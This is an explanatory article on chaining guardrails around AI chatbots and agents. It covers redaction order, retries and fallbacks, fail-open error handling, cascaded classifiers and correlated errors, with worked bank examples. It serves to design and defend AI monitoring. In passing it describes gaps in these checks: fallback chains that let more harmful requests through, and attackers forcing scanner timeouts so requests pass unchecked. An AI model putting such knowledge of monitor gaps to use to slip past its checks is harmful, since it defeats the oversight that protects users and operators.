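# Guardrail chains that share context: how later checks use earlier decisions, and what can go wrong

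## What guardrails in a chain can share

A guardrail is a rule, classifier or language model that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or calls to other software, and can allow, block or change them. One guardrail rarely covers everything its owner worries about. A bank with a customer chatbot, for example, may want to keep account numbers out of its logs, stop strangers from talking the chatbot into a payment, and keep its replies within the bank's policies. Developers therefore run several guardrails in a set order on the same request or session, an arrangement called a chain.

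In the simplest chains, each check receives only the item it judges and returns a verdict, such as allow or block. In other chains, a check also receives shared context, which is any information beyond that item, such as earlier scores, verdicts and reasons, surrounding text, or a record of the session. Shared context can give a later check a fact it needs to judge the item correctly, but it can also carry one check's mistake into the next.

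### Where guardrails sit and what form they take

Suppose a customer writes to the bank's chatbot: "You charged me twice. Please refund £40 to GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32." Microsoft, whose Foundry service hosts AI models for other companies, lets its customers scan for risks at four points, and this message can pass all of them. The message itself is the user input. If the chatbot acts on it, it proposes a tool call, a request to the bank's payment software with an amount and an account. The software returns a tool result. Then the chatbot writes its final output, the reply to the customer. (Microsoft's own usage differs slightly: a guardrail there is a named collection of controls.)

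A guardrail can judge only what passes through its position in the chain. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 routes by which an agent, a model that can act through tools, can affect the world. By their analysis, five of those routes bypass every control outside the operating system's kernel. Ordinary configurations also leave gaps. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns developers that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a workflow and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer, so a refund agent in the middle needs a check on the payment tool itself. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that an output check, unlike checks at other positions, can still stop a bad reply after an attack has influenced the agent.

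Pattern rules take the least computation of any guardrail. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes one that detects IBANs (international bank account numbers). It looks for a country code and two check digits, then verifies the digits by arithmetic. Because pattern rules match only the shape of text, Pydantic's email pattern also matches "git@github.com" in a programmer's command, and removing it breaks the command. Patterns also can't reliably find prompt injection, text that tries to override the system's instructions, because an attacker can write it in ordinary language.

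A trained classifier learns the difference from labelled examples. In *Fence* (2026), small language models trained on synthetic data detected prompt injection and off-topic requests more accurately than large prompted models, and cost less to run. The tests covered the developers' own financial applications, so the result may not hold for other applications.

A developer can use a general-purpose language model as a guardrail without training it, by writing the policy in a prompt and asking for a verdict. OpenAI's example guardrail for a customer-support agent returns its reasoning and a yes or no on whether the user wants help with maths homework. In *Output guardrails* (2024), the team behind GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, describes choosing between one model call per rule and a single call for all the rules. The team chose the single call because it was faster and cheaper,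 and accepted less transparency and some risk that a complicated prompt would fail.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the chatbot model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes words, rather than the text itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) and convert it into a probability of harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also attributes the method's appeal to this saving, since no second language model has to process the text.

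### How to count a guardrail's errors

Classifiers and probes usually produce a score that rises with suspected harm, and a threshold then converts it into allow or block. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold by running a detector over harmless prompts and picking the score that only a chosen share of them, say 1%, exceed.

When a check flags an item that really breaks the policy, the result is a true positive. When it flags a harmless item, the result is a false positive. Three rates follow:

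- Recall is the share of policy-breaking items that the check flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the policy.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. A prompted model may have no visible threshold, but rewording its instructions can have a similar effect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested one judge with four wordings of its prompt. The least sensitive wording caught 11% of injections hidden in outside content, with a false positive rate of 1.4%, while the most sensitive caught 93%, with a false positive rate of 18.9%.

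Precision depends on something else as well, the base rate, which is the share of all items that break the policy:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When harm is rare, even a check with a low false positive rate can flag more harmless items than harmful ones. If 100 of 100,000 messages to the bank are attempts at fraud, a check with 99% recall and a 1.3% false positive rate flags 99 of the frauds and about 1,300 ordinary messages, for a precision of 7%.

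*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) does the same calculation for a prompt-injection detector that looked nearly perfect on its test set. The detector's precision was 0.893 with attacks at 10% of traffic, 0.431 at 1%, and 0.070 at 0.1%. Shire and Kim derived these figures from test-set error rates rather than measuring them on live traffic. Better recall can't raise the last figure much. If 0.1% of traffic is attacks and the false positive rate is 1%, even a check that caught every attack would have a precision of about 9%. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which examines detectors that screen every tool result, reports recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

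A false positive rate measured in the laboratory may also be lower than the rate in real use. Tehabsim and colleagues used a curated collection of instructions to set thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. With those thresholds, one detector flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which of four language models it was guarding.

Better engineering could remove both kinds of error, but only for some policies. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. A ban on printing valid IBANs meets that condition. The proof does not show how often a guard errs in practice, so it gives no reason to think guardrails are useless, but it does mean that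 a chain's designer should often expect errors and ask where they go.

### One message through two chains

Suppose first that the bank's checks share nothing and that any failed check blocks the request. A pattern rule for personal data finds the account number, so the bank refuses the customer for supplying information that a refund requires. The bank then exempts account numbers, and the message reaches a classifier for manipulation, which gives it a score of 0.4 against a threshold of 0.5. The chain allows the message and discards the score. The chatbot proposes a refund, and the check on tool calls receives only an amount and an account, so it cannot distinguish a refund the customer asked for from one triggered by an instruction buried in a document. The last check receives "I have refunded £40" without the request that prompted it.

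False alarms add up in such a chain. If each of four checks wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and they err independently, the chain blocks 3.9% of harmless messages. The bank benefits because a fraud attempt has to get past all four checks.

Companies build chains like this. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) describes a payments system whose older version sent each draft document through separate services for personal data and for content moderation. A draft that failed at either service needed manual review or another attempt. Each service added delay, and different teams wrote slightly different versions of the same rule. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, run specialised checks in parallel on the same event and enforce the most restrictive decision that any of them triggers.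 They argue that this keeps the outcome deterministic and requires no further model to arbitrate. Another advantage of separate checks is that a blind check, one that judges an item without access to earlier verdicts on it, cannot inherit errors from those verdicts.

When the checks share context, the pattern rule replaces the account number with a placeholder and lets the message continue, while the bank's software keeps the real number aside for the payment. The classifier reads the cleaned message, and its score of 0.4 is saved. When the chatbot proposes the refund, the check on tool calls receives the proposed payment, the customer's request and the classifier's score, and can confirm that the customer asked for £40. The check on the reply reads the reply together with the request. A session record lists one refund.

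The customer is better off in this version if every part works. But the check on tool calls now receives a reason for suspicion from earlier in the chain, and if the pattern rule had removed the amount by mistake, the classifier would have judged an altered message instead of the original.

### What passes from one check to another

Five kinds of material passed, or could have passed, through the bank's second chain. The table lists them roughly from least to most interpreted.

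| Shared material | Who produces it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten text | A check that redacts or edits | Later checks, and often the chatbot's model |
| Surrounding text | The user, the model and its tools; the application selects what to include | A check that judges one item within it |
| Score | A classifier, a probe or a prompted model | A routing rule or a costlier check |
| Verdict, with or without reasons | Any check | Enforcement code, a later check, the agent or a human reviewer |
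| Session state | Several checks, turn by turn | Checks on later turns or steps |

A guardrail can share rewritten text, which is the item being checked with part of it changed. In a Pydantic chain, a guard that replaces text passes the new version to every later guard, but a guard that allows the text passes on no comment about it. By default, the placeholder names the kind of information removed, so a later check can still tell that an account number was there. With this kind of redaction, and with rules that route a request by its content, the later check doesn't have to judge the earlier one's opinion.

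Surrounding text is unprocessed material written by other parties, but someone has to choose how much of it each check receives. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the model's answer together with the request. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) gives each guardrail the agent's current plan as well as the proposed tool call and its arguments. Labels also help, and Microsoft advises developers to format prompts so that its guardrails can distinguish the system's instructions from the user's words and the assistant's output. Useful context can also come from outside the conversation, as when a Pydantic guard looks up which service tier a customer pays for.

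A score reduces an item to one number. It keeps detail that the verdict loses, since scores of 0.4 and 0.01 both get the verdict "allow" under the bank's threshold. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute decides the items whose scores are clear and sends the uncertain ones to a check that uses more.

A verdict already includes a threshold or a judgment, and a verdict with reasons adds an argument. For models, though not yet for agents, Microsoft lets developers choose between blocking a flagged item and only annotating it, which leaves the decision to the software that reads the annotation. In OpenAI's toolkit, a guardrail that trips on the final output throws an error. In *GuardianAgentBench*, a guardrail can return corrective feedback to the agent, and if the agent runs out of retries, a human reviewer receives the interaction history and all the feedback so far. The earlier scores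 or verdicts may sway that reviewer, or a later model in the same role, a problem called anchoring. Sometimes the aim is to reuse a verdict rather than judge again. When a long-running workflow restarts after a crash, Pydantic's software can replay the recorded verdict, so the bank pays for the classifier once and the answer cannot change on recovery.

Session state is a record that checks keep across the turns of a conversation or the steps of an agent. The detectors that Shire and Kim tested have no session state, since each receives a single string and keeps nothing for the next request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters take conversation history into account, because a user can spread a harmful request over several turns. A transcript alone would count as surrounding text, because session state includes conclusions that the checks themselves record, such as a running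 risk score or the number of refunds so far.

A designer can let guardrails share some kinds of material and not others. *MAS-Guard* includes the history before the current event in its general definition of a guardrail, but its specialised checks run in parallel and do not wait for one another's verdicts. The bank could likewise give its check on tool calls the customer's message but not the 0.4.

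## How checks pass on rewritten text and route requests

In the bank's second chain, a pattern rule replaced the customer's account number with a placeholder before the message went to a classifier. For each check, the builder of such a chain decides which version of the text the next check receives and whether the next check runs. Both decisions are software settings, and two toolkits document these settings in enough detail to trace the bank's message through them.

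### Control flow in two toolkits

Pydantic's toolkit runs input guards in the order the developer lists them. Each guard takes the current text and returns an outcome. After "allow", the next guard receives the same text. After "replace", every remaining guard receives the substituted text, and so does the model if the chain finishes. "Block" ends the chain because it leaves no text for later guards to check. Blocking an input skips the model call and returns a refusal message. Blocking an output raises an error instead, because the model has already written something the developer doesn't want to expose, and the calling application must handle it.

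"Retry" also ends the chain, and it is valid only after the model has produced something. A guard on the final output can send the answer back with an instruction, such as to cite a source, and the model tries again up to a fixed limit. A guard on a tool call's arguments triggers a retry before the tool has run, but a retry triggered by a guard on the result runs the tool again. If a guard rejects the format of the payment software's receipt, the retry could therefore refund the bank's customer a second time.

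Guards can also return true or false. Pydantic's software currently converts any other value to true or false by Python's rules, under which every non-empty string counts as true. A classifier that returns the label "unsafe" therefore lets the text through by mistake. The software prints a warning, and a future release will raise an error.

LiteLLM is a gateway, software that forwards requests from many applications to many model providers. Under its simple policy, all guardrails run in parallel and any failure blocks the request. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* describes the alternative, a pipeline of ordered steps. Each step's on_pass and on_fail settings can each be set to continue to the next step, allow the request, block it, or return a custom message. The pass_data setting forwards modified text to the next step.

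In the documented example, the first step masks personal data with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding it, and the second checks for prompt injection with a detector from the company Lakera. The masking step has on_pass set to "next", on_fail to "block" and pass_data to "true". It would replace the account number in the bank's message with a placeholder before the message reaches Lakera's detector. If the message passes that check, the request is allowed.

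The word "allow" means different things in the two toolkits. In Pydantic's chain it sends the text to the next guard, while in LiteLLM's pipeline it skips any remaining steps and lets the request proceed. If a LiteLLM developer sets on_pass to "allow" on the first of three steps, every request that passes that step skips the other two.

Some developers want the chain to stop at the first block because this saves computation. Portkey's *Sequential guardrails are now live!* suggests checking the format of a request before running a compute-heavy safety check with a language model. But skipped checks produce no results. If the bank counts how often its last guard fires, the count covers only messages that passed the earlier guards, so it is a poor measure of how the guard would perform alone. Adobe's *guardrails for ai ethics and safety* offers a choice between a "failure", which lets the remaining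 guardrails run and collects their error messages before the software rejects the request, and a "fatal" result, which stops everything at once.

### Where to put a redactor

Pydantic advises developers to put a redactor first, so that every later guard receives cleaned text. The advice is sound when later checks run on another company's servers, because the redactor keeps details such as account numbers from that company. Portkey also gives the example of a compliance check that runs only on sanitised text. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* documents a fixed order in which one check runs before redaction. A keyword filter reads the original message, then Presidio masks personal data, and the checks that use a language model run afterwards.

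But a redactor may remove information that a later check needs. Suppose the bank keeps a list of accounts that fraudsters have used before. If the redactor replaces the requested account number with a placeholder, a later check can't compare it with the list. Or a customer might forward a suspicious message and ask whether it is genuine. The best evidence of fraud is the misspelled domain in the sender's address, which an email redactor deletes. The bank could run such checks before the redactor, or it could first work out the relevant fact, such as whether the account is on the list, and pass that along with the redacted text.

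The form of the placeholder determines how much evidence remains for later checks. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares four redactors on 100 synthetic résumés. All four give each distinct value its own numbered placeholder, so a later reader can still tell the applicant from the referee, which wouldn't be possible if both names were replaced with a single word such as "redacted". Versions of "Andre Kowalczyk" that differ only in capitalization share a number, but "Andre" alone gets a different one, so a later check that counted people would find one too many.

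Redactors also miss some personal data, and later steps may treat the text that still contains it as clean. The pattern-only redactor in that comparison caught 800 of 900 personal values, or 88.9%. It missed the 100 referees' names, one per résumé, because a name that the system doesn't already know has no fixed pattern to match. The three redactors that added a model for recognising names caught all 900. The test documents were short, shared a common layout and used a small set of names, so these results are not a reason to expect a perfect score on real customer messages.

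The opposite error, removing harmless text, can damage the request. The name-recognition model tagged "jack" in "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, as a person, so Yashwant and colleagues needed a list of exceptions to keep the skill in the résumé. Pydantic's card-number pattern accepts any run of 13 to 19 digits that starts with 2 to 6 and passes a checksum, and some ordinary numbers pass by chance. The order of patterns within a redactor also matters. Pydantic's software looks for IBANs before card numbers so that it doesn't label an account number written with spaces as a card.

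The git address that Pydantic's email pattern mistakes for an email is a worse case. An input guard rewrites the prompt in place, so the model and any later guards receive only the broken command. The later guards can't compare it with the original, and the model may try to help the programmer fix an error that the guardrail introduced. For agents that handle code, Pydantic recommends limiting the redactor to social security numbers, card numbers and IBANs, or moving it to the output.

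### What a redaction leaves in storage

A redactor changes the text that moves along the chain, but unredacted copies may exist elsewhere. Pydantic's software writes a cleaned prompt back to the conversation's history only if the chain finishes. Suppose the bank runs a redactor and then a guard that blocks any message containing the phrase "internal-only". If a message contains both an account number and that phrase, the redactor removes the number and the guard then blocks the message. The chain ends before the software saves the cleaned version, so the original stays in the history, which later steps may send to the model again.

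Pydantic suggests putting the redactor last when this matters. That order prevents later guards from undoing the redaction, but it lets earlier guards read the original. By the same rules, a block from an earlier guard would stop the redactor from running, and the original would presumably stay in the history then too. A bank that wants its blocked messages redacted probably needs a separate step for the history. Similarly, when a guard replaces the arguments of a tool call, the tool runs with the new arguments, but the history keeps the ones the model first wrote.

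Netresearch, the company that develops an extension connecting the website software TYPO3 to language models, made and documented a mistake of this kind. The project keeps architecture decision records, which are dated notes of design choices and the reasons for them. Under the rules in TYPO3's *Architecture Decision Records*, a record keeps its original reasoning even after a later decision overturns part of it, so readers can follow both the mistake and the correction.

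Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026), dated 18 July, introduced guardrails for model responses. Netresearch's extension handles each request with nested layers of software, ordered by priority number. A request passes through the layers from the highest number to the lowest before reaching the model provider, and the response travels back out through them. The guardrail layer was outermost, at 115. The layer that records statistics came next, at 110, followed by two layers, at 105 and 100, that store responses so they can be reused for repeated requests.

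Because the guardrail was outermost, outside the statistics layer, its denials did not raise the provider's failure rate. This was correct, since a denial is a policy decision and not a provider failure. But responses travelling outward reached the storage layers before the guardrail. If the model repeated a secret, the layer at 105 saved the full response for 24 hours, possibly in a store shared with other systems, before the guardrail masked the secret for the reader. A test that checked only the final response would not have revealed the stored secret.

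On 19 July Netresearch moved the guardrail layer to position 90, inside both storage layers, so it now redacts or blocks a response before anything saves it. To keep the statistics accurate, Netresearch marked the guardrail's exceptions as policy outcomes, which the statistics layer counts as successful runs by the provider. The move also fixed retries. Previously, when a guardrail requested a new answer, the storage layer could return the saved one, so the guardrail could have checked the same text again. The request now goes back to the provider.

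In this extension, the layers that check responses have no access to outgoing messages, so a guardrail there could not inspect or rewrite prompts. Netresearch's *ADR-087* (2026) therefore puts the input checks in an earlier component that holds the messages, where a redactor can change them before the call. Netresearch's *ADR-098* (2026) describes the same obstacle in the services for images, speech and translation. Requests to those services had begun to pass through the layers, but a layer still could not write a redacted prompt back into the request.

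### Why a check beside the model cannot rewrite the prompt

A check by a language model can take long enough for users to notice, so developers often start it at the same time as the main model's call. If the check passes, it has added no waiting time. If it blocks, the software cancels the call.

A guardrail that runs in parallel with the model can't rewrite the model's input. Suppose a bank's software sends a customer's message to the chatbot's model and to a guardrail at the same time, and the guardrail finds an account number in it 300 milliseconds later. The guardrail can produce a cleaned copy, but the model is already working from the original, and the model's provider already has the account number. Pydantic's software therefore raises an error when a guard in parallel mode returns "replace". Similarly, in LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, developers' own code can modify or reject the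 input if it runs before the model call, but can only reject it if it runs alongside the call.

TrueFoundry, which also sells a gateway, uses a sensible design. Its gateway waits for the guardrails that rewrite input to finish, then sends the rewritten prompt to the model while running the remaining input checks. If one of those checks fails, the gateway cancels the model call. A late block can still waste money, since the model may have already finished its answer. But it can still prevent a wrong payment, at least in Pydantic's toolkit, where tools don't run until the parallel guard returns its result.

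Two rewriting checks can also interfere with each other when they run in parallel. Suppose one removes account numbers, the other removes phone numbers, and both start from the original message. If the software keeps only the result that arrives last, that version still contains the numbers the other check removed. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns of such errors, which depend on the order and timing of the parallel checks, and recommends running such checks in sequence.

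Waiting for a redactor adds very little delay. Yashwant and colleagues tested three model-based redactors, whose median times ranged from 13.48 to 37.59 milliseconds per résumé. The median language-model call in their comparison took 9,120 milliseconds, so even the slowest redactor added only 0.41%. Their résumés averaged 523 characters, and longer documents would take longer, but the gap is wide enough that the reason to run checks in parallel is to avoid waiting for slow classifiers and prompted models.

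Streaming puts the same limit on outputs, because it shows the user an answer while the model is still writing it, and a redactor cannot take back words the user has already read. By default, OpenAI's guardrail library waits for every check to finish before it shows the answer, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* presents streaming as faster but less safe. TrueFoundry skips output guardrails when an application streams. Netresearch's *ADR-086* (2026) has the extension check the assembled answer once the stream ends and log a warning, which helps an administrator but not the user. For some kinds of streaming, Pydantic holds back each piece of text or tool call until that piece is complete, checks it, and then releases it.

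### How a second try lets more through

A developer who uses a chain to rewrite text usually wants every check to run. When a chain routes requests, a verdict can instead decide which check runs next, or whether any does. In one example, which LiteLLM calls a fallback, the gateway first runs a fast filter and allows any request that passes. A request that fails goes to a stricter filter, and the gateway allows it if it passes there. A second LiteLLM example follows the same steps but uses the same guardrail both times.

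Both examples appear to add protection, and against harmful requests both subtract it. The first filter's pass is final, so the second filter never receives the harmful requests that the first one missed. It receives only requests that the first one stopped, and all it can do is stop them again or release them. If the first check wrongly passes a share m₁ of harmful requests and the second wrongly passes a share m₂, and their errors are independent, then

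share of harmful requests allowed = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

If a check wrongly passes 10% of harmful requests, and a failure triggers an independent second try with the same check, the chain allows 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of them, because a harmful request now has to fail twice before the chain stops it. With five tries, the chain would allow 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. Using a stricter fallback that passes only 2% for the second try lowers the share to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 11.8%, which is still worse than the first check alone. Even a fallback that passed nothing harmful would leave the share at 10%.

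In return, the developer gets fewer false alarms, because a harmless request is now blocked only if both checks flag it. Suppose the first check blocks 5% of harmless requests, the stricter one blocks 10%, and 1% of all requests are harmful. If we still assume that the checks' errors are independent, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests allowed | Harmless requests blocked | Precision of the blocks |
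|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 10% | 5% | 15.4% |
| Same check again after a failure, and a pass allows | 19% | 0.25% | 76.6% |
| Stricter check after a failure, and a pass allows | 11.8% | 0.5% | 64.1% |
| First and stricter check must both pass | 0.2% | 14.5% | 6.5% |

The last row uses the same two checks as the row above it, but changes the first step's on_pass to "next" and on_fail to "block", so the stricter check examines what the first one let through. A developer who adds a second check to catch missed attacks wants this version, but could easily copy the fallback example by mistake.

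The fallback version makes sense when the first check is deliberately oversensitive. Suppose a fast filter misses 1% of harmful requests but flags 20% of harmless ones, and the stricter check from the table reviews everything it flags. The chain then allows about 3% of harmful requests and blocks 2% of harmless ones. The stricter check alone would allow 2% and block 10%, and it would have to run on every request instead of roughly a fifth of them. If the fast filter returns a score, the developer can choose its threshold with this trade-off in mind.

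These figures assume that errors are independent, which is often false. If a check always gives the same answer to the same text, retrying it changes nothing, so the retry figure would stay at 10% and the false alarms at 5%. With the stricter fallback, the share of harmful requests allowed would be between 10% and 12%, depending on how often the two checks miss the same requests. Shared errors matter much more when a request must pass both checks, because they could raise the share allowed from 0.2% to as much as 2%. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that combining separate measurements of seven safeguards underestimated the attacks that got past the full stack in every case where the data could show a difference.

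Rechecking the same text with the guardrail is also different from asking the model for new text, although developers call both a retry. In Pydantic's and Netresearch's software, an output retry asks the model for a new answer, which the guardrail then checks. Suppose the model breaks the policy in 20% of its answers to some question, and the guardrail misses 10% of those and never flags a good answer. Rechecking each flagged answer, and releasing it if it passes, would leave 3.8% of users with a bad one (19% of the 20%). Asking for a new answer and checking that instead would leave about 2.4%, if the new answer is as likely to break the policy as the first. The second figure is lower because a new answer is often acceptable, whereas rechecking a bad answer can only release it by mistake.

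### Retries after an error

LiteLLM recommends running the same guardrail twice for a narrower purpose, to recover from transient errors such as timeouts and rate limits. A timeout carries no information about the request, because the guardrail never returned a verdict. Suppose 1% of calls time out regardless of content, and the gateway retries only those. If the retries succeed, the guardrail wrongly passes 10% of harmful requests, the same rate as without timeouts.

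LiteLLM's retry example uses on_fail to trigger the second try, but on_fail also covers real verdicts, so a flagged message gets a second try just as a message that met a rate limit does. In April 2026, LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* added an optional on_error setting. According to a preview build of LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder*, each step now ends in a pass, a fail if the guardrail objected to the content, or an error if there was a technical fault. With on_fail set to "block" and on_error to "next", the gateway blocks flagged messages at once and retries only after technical faults. If the developer leaves on_error unset, errors still follow on_fail, so older configurations continue to handle fails and errors the same way.

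The chain also needs a rule for what happens when the last attempt errors. The preview's example sends requests to a backup scanner when the main one is down, and allows them if the backup fails too. If each scanner is down 1% of the time and their outages are unrelated, one request in 10,000 passes unchecked. If both depend on the same network connection, the figure could be one in 100. An attacker who could make both scanners time out, perhaps with very long messages, could get requests through unchecked without waiting for an outage.

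Suppliers choose different defaults for when a check fails, even within one gateway. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes an integration that lets the request proceed if the check doesn't return a valid result, and that treats a score below 0 or above 1 as invalid. Fiddler's integration for the same gateway blocks by default when the guardrail is unreachable. Mend's *Error handling* describes a system that lets the request continue but marks the result as a failed execution so that the application can react. TrueFoundry offers a mode that blocks violations and ignores errors, and calls it the safest default because an outage at a guardrail supplier then doesn't take the application down. That reasoning suits a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but for the bank's check on payments, delaying a refund by an hour does less harm than letting it through unchecked.

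Even a correct configuration can fail if the software reports a verdict as an error. Netresearch found that its test page for tools returned an HTTP 500 server error whenever a guardrail denied a response, and recorded the run as a crash. The page now returns a normal reply that names the guardrail and its reason. LiteLLM's April release includes a similar fix for Google's Model Armor, whose blocks during streaming now return a bad request code instead of a server error. Client software often resends a request automatically after a server error, so a block reported that way can trigger the retry that the developer had tried to prevent.

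## How scores from a cheap check guide a costlier one

If the bank's software keeps each message's score from the first check, it can use a cascade. It immediately allows a message that scored 0.01 but runs a slower, more accurate check on the customer's refund request, which scored 0.4.

### Two thresholds

A cascade has a cheap check A, a costlier check B, and two thresholds on A's score:

- At or below the lower threshold, the software allows the request.
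- At or above the upper threshold, it blocks the request.
- Between the two, it runs B.

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, the refund request would go to B, which might be a language model that reads the whole conversation. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more requests to B, which uses more compute and leaves fewer decisions to A.

The design goes back to the face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001. It moved a small window across a photograph and ran a series of increasingly complex classifiers at each position, stopping as soon as one rejected the window. The first classifier used only two image features. It let through nearly every face and about 40% of the windows without faces, so the later classifiers had far fewer windows to examine.

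Viola and Jones's early classifiers could reject a window but could not declare it a face. A guardrail cascade can be one-sided in the same way, so that A can allow a request but never block one, which suits a crude A that raises many false alarms. A cascade can also have more than two stages. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes one that runs pattern rules first, then a small classifier on a CPU, then a language model on a GPU. Each stage can block, allow or escalate.

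In every version, as in fallback routing, B can't catch a harmful request that A has allowed.

### Why a classifier chain is different

The similarly named classifier chain gives one item several labels. Each classifier receives the item and the labels earlier classifiers gave it. Suppose the bank labels messages for impersonation and fraud. The fraud classifier receives the message and a 1 or a 0 for impersonation, and can learn from its training examples that messages marked 1 are fraudulent much more often. Two separate classifiers couldn't use that connection.

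However, a mistake by an early classifier can cause mistakes in later ones. If the first classifier outputs 0 for a skilled impostor, the fraud classifier takes that wrong label as an input and may miss a fraud it would have caught from the text alone. The order also matters, because only the later classifiers benefit from the earlier labels. One remedy is to train several chains in random orders and combine their predictions by majority vote.

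In a cascade where check B's verdict is final, check A's score decides only whether B runs. A can wrongly keep a request from reaching B, but B judges every request it receives without seeing A's score. If the developer also gives B the score, the cascade takes on the weakness of a classifier chain, in which one classifier's error can mislead the next, because the score may pull B's verdict toward A's.

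### How much precision the second check adds

Suppose the bank receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. Check A has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, so it flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 950 / 5,900, or 16.1%. If the bank blocked everything A flagged, about five out of six blocked requests would be harmless.

The bank instead sends the requests A flags to check B and treats B's verdict as final. B has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Assume for now that the two checks' errors are independent given the true label, so B's rates are the same for requests A flagged as for those it didn't. B then flags 855 of the 950 harmful requests and 99 of the 4,950 harmless ones. Precision rises to 89.6%, and recall falls to 85.5%.

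But B's 2% false-alarm rate is an average over all harmless requests, and the ones A wrongly flags are those that look most like fraud, such as a message from a customer who forwards a suspicious email and asks whether it is genuine. If B wrongly flags 20% of these, the bank blocks 990 harmless requests instead of 99, and precision is only 46.3%.

B's overall false positive rate could still be 2% in this case. If B ran on all the traffic, it would flag 1,980 harmless requests, including 990 that A also flags. Testing B alone on ordinary traffic would therefore not reveal the problem. In the extreme case, A flags everything that B would flag, so the cascade blocks the same requests B would block by itself.

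| Arrangement | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 950 | 4,950 | 16.1% | 95% |
| B alone, on every request | 900 | 1,980 | 31.3% | 90% |
| A then B, errors independent | 855 | 99 | 89.6% | 85.5% |
| A then B, B flags 20% of A's false alarms | 855 | 990 | 46.3% | 85.5% |
| A then B, A flags everything B would flag | 900 | 1,980 | 31.3% | 90% |

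All three cascades run B on 5,900 requests instead of 100,000, so the bank saves compute as long as A uses little. The gain in precision depends on how many errors A and B share, and the cascade in the last row is no more precise than B alone.

The same calculation is simpler in odds, meaning the number of harmful requests for each harmless one:

odds after both checks = odds before × (recall of A / false positive rate of A) × (recall of B / false positive rate of B), with B's two rates measured on the requests that A flags

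The odds that a request is harmful start at 1 to 99. A flag from A multiplies them by 95/5, or 19. If the two checks' errors are independent, a flag from B then multiplies them by 90/2, or 45, which gives about 8.6 harmful requests for each harmless one. If B flags 20% of A's false alarms, its flag multiplies the odds by only 90/20, or 4.5. A fairly weak association is enough to cause this tenfold drop in the final odds. The correlation between the two checks' false alarms in this example is about 0.29, where 0 means no association and 1 means that both checks err on exactly the same requests.

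B can also overrule A when A is right, as it does for 95 harmful requests in the independent case. An upper threshold, above which the software blocks a request without running B, reduces these errors. Suppose 300 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones score above it. If the errors are otherwise independent, the cascade now blocks 885 harmful requests and about 109 harmless ones. Recall rises from 85.5% to 88.5%, and precision barely changes, at 89.0%. The upper threshold helps here because A is almost always right when it gives its highest scores. A developer would need to confirm this before setting one.

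### How often checks make the same mistakes

Software engineers have tried to get independent errors before, with disappointing results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's test of N-version programming, in which programmers independently write several versions of the same program in the hope that the versions will have different bugs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their errors had been independent, because people with similar training made similar mistakes in the hard parts of the problem. The paper also cites a comparison of code by twelve language models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

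Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran a similar test on guardrails for agents' actions. The test used 560 actions that a guardrail should block, a rule layer of 174 text patterns, and four judges, which were language models prompted for a verdict. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and the measured rate was 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss the same action 1.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but the measured rate was 5.2%.

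Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

n = ln(share that all layers miss) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third as much as an independent check would have. For the rule layer and the judge, n is about 2.1.

The obvious explanation is that language models have difficulty with many of the same actions, and pattern rules with different ones. Yang's data are consistent with this but don't establish it. Some actions are hard for any check, and this shared difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the overlap between judges, depending on how Yang measured it.

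A check's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to its value in a group. When Yang added a set of rules about cloud services, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by 20%, but the layer caught no more of the actions that a group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of the actions when used alone, still caught two or three actions that each group of three judges had failed to stop. These results count a judge's request for human review as a failure to stop the action. Yang found that counting such requests as successes reversed five conclusions, so anyone measuring a cascade that ends with a human reviewer should decide beforehand how to count them.

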